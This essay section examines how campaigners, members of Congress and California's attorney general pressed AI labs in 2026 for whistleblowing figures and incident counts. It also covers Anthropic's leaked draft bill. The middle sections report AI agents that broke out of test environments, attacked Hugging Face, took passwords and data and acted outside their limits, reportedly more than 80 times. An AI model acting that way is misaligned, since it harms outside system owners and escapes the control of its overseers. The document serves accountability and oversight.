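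AIWI could have done more to reward the labs that responded. In June 2026 the scoreboard on its campaign page, *AI Companies*, still had a "No" for Anthropic. Perhaps AIWI didn't think one policy was enough, or perhaps nobody had updated the page. Either way, a lab gains less from answering if the people who asked still list it with the labs that didn't answer.

The campaign's harder request is for results, such as how many reports a lab receives, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of them leave after reporting. No lab had published such figures by June 2026. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases, so the labs can't easily argue that publishing them is impractical.

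### Ticking boxes

The Future of Life Institute asks about whistleblowing in its AI Safety Index questionnaire, mostly through multiple-choice questions. In July 2025 it published answers from OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, skipped the whole section by choosing "Prefer not to answer". Under the model, this is a sign that Zhipu's policy is poor, although it may only mean that nobody there had time to fill in the form.

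Companies have made admissions in answer to multiple-choice questions that their press offices would be unlikely to volunteer. xAI acknowledged that its policy protected only current employees and that it had none of the listed ways of getting technical expertise for an investigation. xAI and OpenAI both said they had no specific deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. Six months later, OpenAI's new policy set a target of two business days for a first reply to a report of misconduct. The questionnaire may not have influenced this change, though OpenAI knew that the institute would ask again.

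A ticked answer is still only the company's claim. The institute asked companies whether their agreements with staff contained confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter them from disclosing safety concerns. xAI ticked "No". OpenAI said it had confidentiality clauses that could affect some public disclosures but not reports inside the company or to regulators. OpenAI's answer is easier to believe because confidentiality clauses are so common at technology companies, though xAI's looks better in a table. The institute could have tested xAI's answer by asking for a blank copy of its contract.

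### Letters from Congress

On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 numbered questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for the logs. They asked, for example, how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had taken unauthorised action outside its limits. The last question was what OpenAI still didn't know about the incident. A smaller group wrote to Anthropic, which had found three cases of its models reaching the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

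OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and referred the members to a conference talk, its blog post and the reports by METR and Redwood Research. This was not necessarily evasive, because METR's report was much more detailed than most companies' letters to Congress and OpenAI had given METR's researchers access. But Casar (2026) objected in a second letter that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators was no substitute for releasing the logs. He also pointed out that METR could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it couldn't examine the agents' use of message boards from May onwards.

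Casar listed nine sets of questions that he considered unanswered, including these:

- how many times models had got onto the internet from training or test environments without authorisation;
- whether OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as press reports claimed;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework, and who had decided;
- what happened to the passwords and data that the models took.

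In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe them or say how many there were. Anthropic had not provided a count either. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) singles out Anthropic's failure to say how often its models had acted outside their authorised environment. Because Casar had asked both companies, readers could see that Anthropic, the most careful-sounding lab, had omitted a count just as its main rival had.

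Neither company had to answer. According to The Next Web, members of the minority party can't call a hearing, issue a subpoena or compel a witness. Casar also asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings, but Johnson had spoken in June of a "light touch". Local politicians had more power to compel answers. In October, the speaker of the New York City Council threatened the labs with subpoenas.

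Casar wrote to Altman again on 29 October, this time with 19 other House Democrats. They asked what the three dismissed safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter's most serious allegation, which the members took from the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

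In August, the members had specifically asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). They now wrote that OpenAI's reply had not mentioned the two employees. If the newspaper's account is right, this was a significant omission. Congress could notice the omission only because somebody had talked to a journalist, and that person's story would have been less damaging if the members hadn't already asked about warnings.

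On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring system, when run on records of the Hugging Face attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Companies tend to publish favorable results like this without being asked. Casar's unanswered questions may have a better chance of being answered in January, when Democrats take control of the House and can subpoena the answers.

### What a subpoena added

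California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September for information about the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In OpenAI's first response, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

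California had sued OpenAI by 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says it got public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models, had published detailed reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said that every major lab had identified the same problem and that the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

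These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI has published a lot about incidents that outsiders already know about, but the state wants to know about the others. OpenAI may also have good reasons to redact some messages, because they could describe weaknesses in another organisation's computers that criminals could still use. A judge can inspect such material privately, which neither Casar nor a journalist could arrange.

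The subpoena does seem to have produced one important fact. The state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked for counts of this kind in August and received none. Pusateri did not dispute the figure in the statement AP quotes. The figure is hard to interpret because the state doesn't explain in the opening of its complaint what OpenAI counted. The incidents could be anything from break-ins at other companies, which would be extraordinary in such numbers, to attempts to open a blocked web page, which might be routine.

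The complaint also bears on the dispute over when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If California describes OpenAI's position accurately, Reuters' sources were right that the company had not discovered the attack itself.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. These are still allegations, and OpenAI has yet to present its defence in court. But the company's silence could now hurt it, because the state can use that silence to argue that nobody knows how far the danger extends. Bonta's office has also invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and an employee who reads the complaint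 can see which facts the state lacks.

Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, also want information from OpenAI about the attack, Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several labs at once and could ask them all the same questions, which California has not done. But the public may have to wait a long time for the answers.

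### Anthropic's leaked bill

Few outsiders could have questioned Anthropic about its draft federal AI bill, because they didn't know that it existed. The company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Politico obtained it in October, and Anthropic confirmed on the 16th that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

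The leak mattered partly because it let anyone compare the bill with a position Anthropic had already taken publicly. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a hostile commentary by thezvi, quotes his statement at length. The table shows the draft, as described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, alongside the main objections and Cimino's replies.

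| Subject | Leaked draft | Main objection | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Replaces most of the leading state laws with weaker ones | Will revise; states should keep a role in areas such as evaluator standards and a lab's ability to shut down a model |
| Stopping a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington; no other agency may act | Too slow and difficult in an emergency | Courts need a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power |
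| Size of the danger | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries | The Hugging Face attack came nowhere near this | The figures come from California law, but it is probably time to reconsider them |
| Evaluators | Labs may pay them directly if the pay doesn't depend on the results | Without licences, evaluators may compete to be lenient | Proposals are coming, including on "evaluator shopping" |

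Cimino's defence of the threshold is accurate but incomplete. California uses those figures to define which risks a developer must plan for and which warnings the law protects. Anthropic's draft uses them to define when a government may stop a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. But thezvi exaggerates by saying that an attack like the one on Hugging Face wouldn't trigger anything. Cimino says the draft requires labs to report when a model breaks out and gains access to outside systems, and it lets a court halt a model that a lab uses only internally, which even thezvi calls a big improvement.

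The critics disagreed about how bad the draft was. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects their first reactions. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer, thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act then before the House. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, thought passing it would leave people less protected than they already were. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that labs could write and relax their own safety criteria but liked the access the draft gave evaluators, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The former White House AI adviser David Sacks warned that the draft would cover too many companies and harm start-ups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта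 об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made the hardest objection to answer, arguing that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and so, by Anthropic's own standard, should not override any state law. Cimino replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted passed. Such compromises are normal in negotiations with Congress, but in June Anthropic had made a strong federal law a condition for overriding state laws.

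Bullock suggests, more sympathetically, that the emergency powers are weak because a hostile president could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since in June the government used export controls to make it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But that doesn't explain why the draft would also limit the states. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same federal court, so that one cabinet member couldn't block action by doing nothing. He also notes that under the draft any order to stop a model would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its whole case again.

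Anthropic promised to revise the bill two days after it confirmed the leak, the fastest concession in this record. The critics had the exact text and Anthropic's earlier statements, and some of them were people whose good opinion its staff care about. But a promise can be made quickly, and in early November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) was still describing an early, private draft. Wiblin notes that the changes Anthropic had outlined would not let states halt a model themselves. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication.

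Only Anthropic had to answer these questions, because only its draft leaked. Other labs lobby Congress too, and any text they have circulated could be better or much worse. Legislators and journalists could ask every lab to publish the bill language it sends to Congress, starting with Anthropic's revised version.

### Writing a question that is hard to dodge

One of the questions that Casar repeated in September was whether OpenAI would commit to guardrails that guarantee no recurrence. No honest engineer could guarantee that. A "yes" would be impossible to check and a "no" would make headlines, so OpenAI had every reason to ignore it. His question about how often models had got onto the internet was much better, because the answer is a number. It could be more precise still:

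> Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, how many times did an AI model that your company was training, testing or using internally access an outside computer system without authorisation? In each case, when did it happen, who owned the system, who noticed first, how long did it take them to notice, and when did you tell the owner? How many model runs did you search to find these cases?

A lab could not answer this question with a blog post about one incident. Outsiders could check part of the answer, because the owners of the affected systems would know whether the lab had contacted them. If a lab left out a case like the German wiki, the people who found it could say so.

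The last sentence of the question makes the answers comparable. Without the number of runs, a lab that searched carefully would look worse than one that hardly searched. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases, or about two in every 100,000. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 can't be compared with that, because outsiders don't know how many runs it covers or whether the two companies counted the same things.

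Asking the same question in the same words every quarter would deal with Dye's problem. A lab might truthfully say the first time that it had never counted. If it said so again three months later, it would have chosen not to find out. Repeating the question also reveals changes in the answers, as when xAI gave the Future of Life Institute quite different accounts of its whistleblowing policy within a few months.

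But even a good question needs a penalty for not answering. If staying silent in the earlier model brings a penalty worth p on the severity scale, the threshold becomes 1 − 2c + 2p. With c = 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, and a penalty of 0.1 makes every lab answer. So the penalty only has to match the cost of answering. For a trivial accident, that cost might be a few days of staff time, and bad publicity could be enough of a penalty. For an accident that could lose the company a lawsuit, the cost is far higher, and a lab would rather pay a modest fine than answer.

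Officials could also encourage labs to disclose incidents, for example by promising lower penalties for those reported promptly and in full. They should publish what they safely can, since people outside Bonta's office know about the 80 incidents only because he put them in a public complaint. Journalists and researchers can't impose fines, but they can ask early, so that if a regulator later demands the same information, the lab can't claim that nobody had asked for it.
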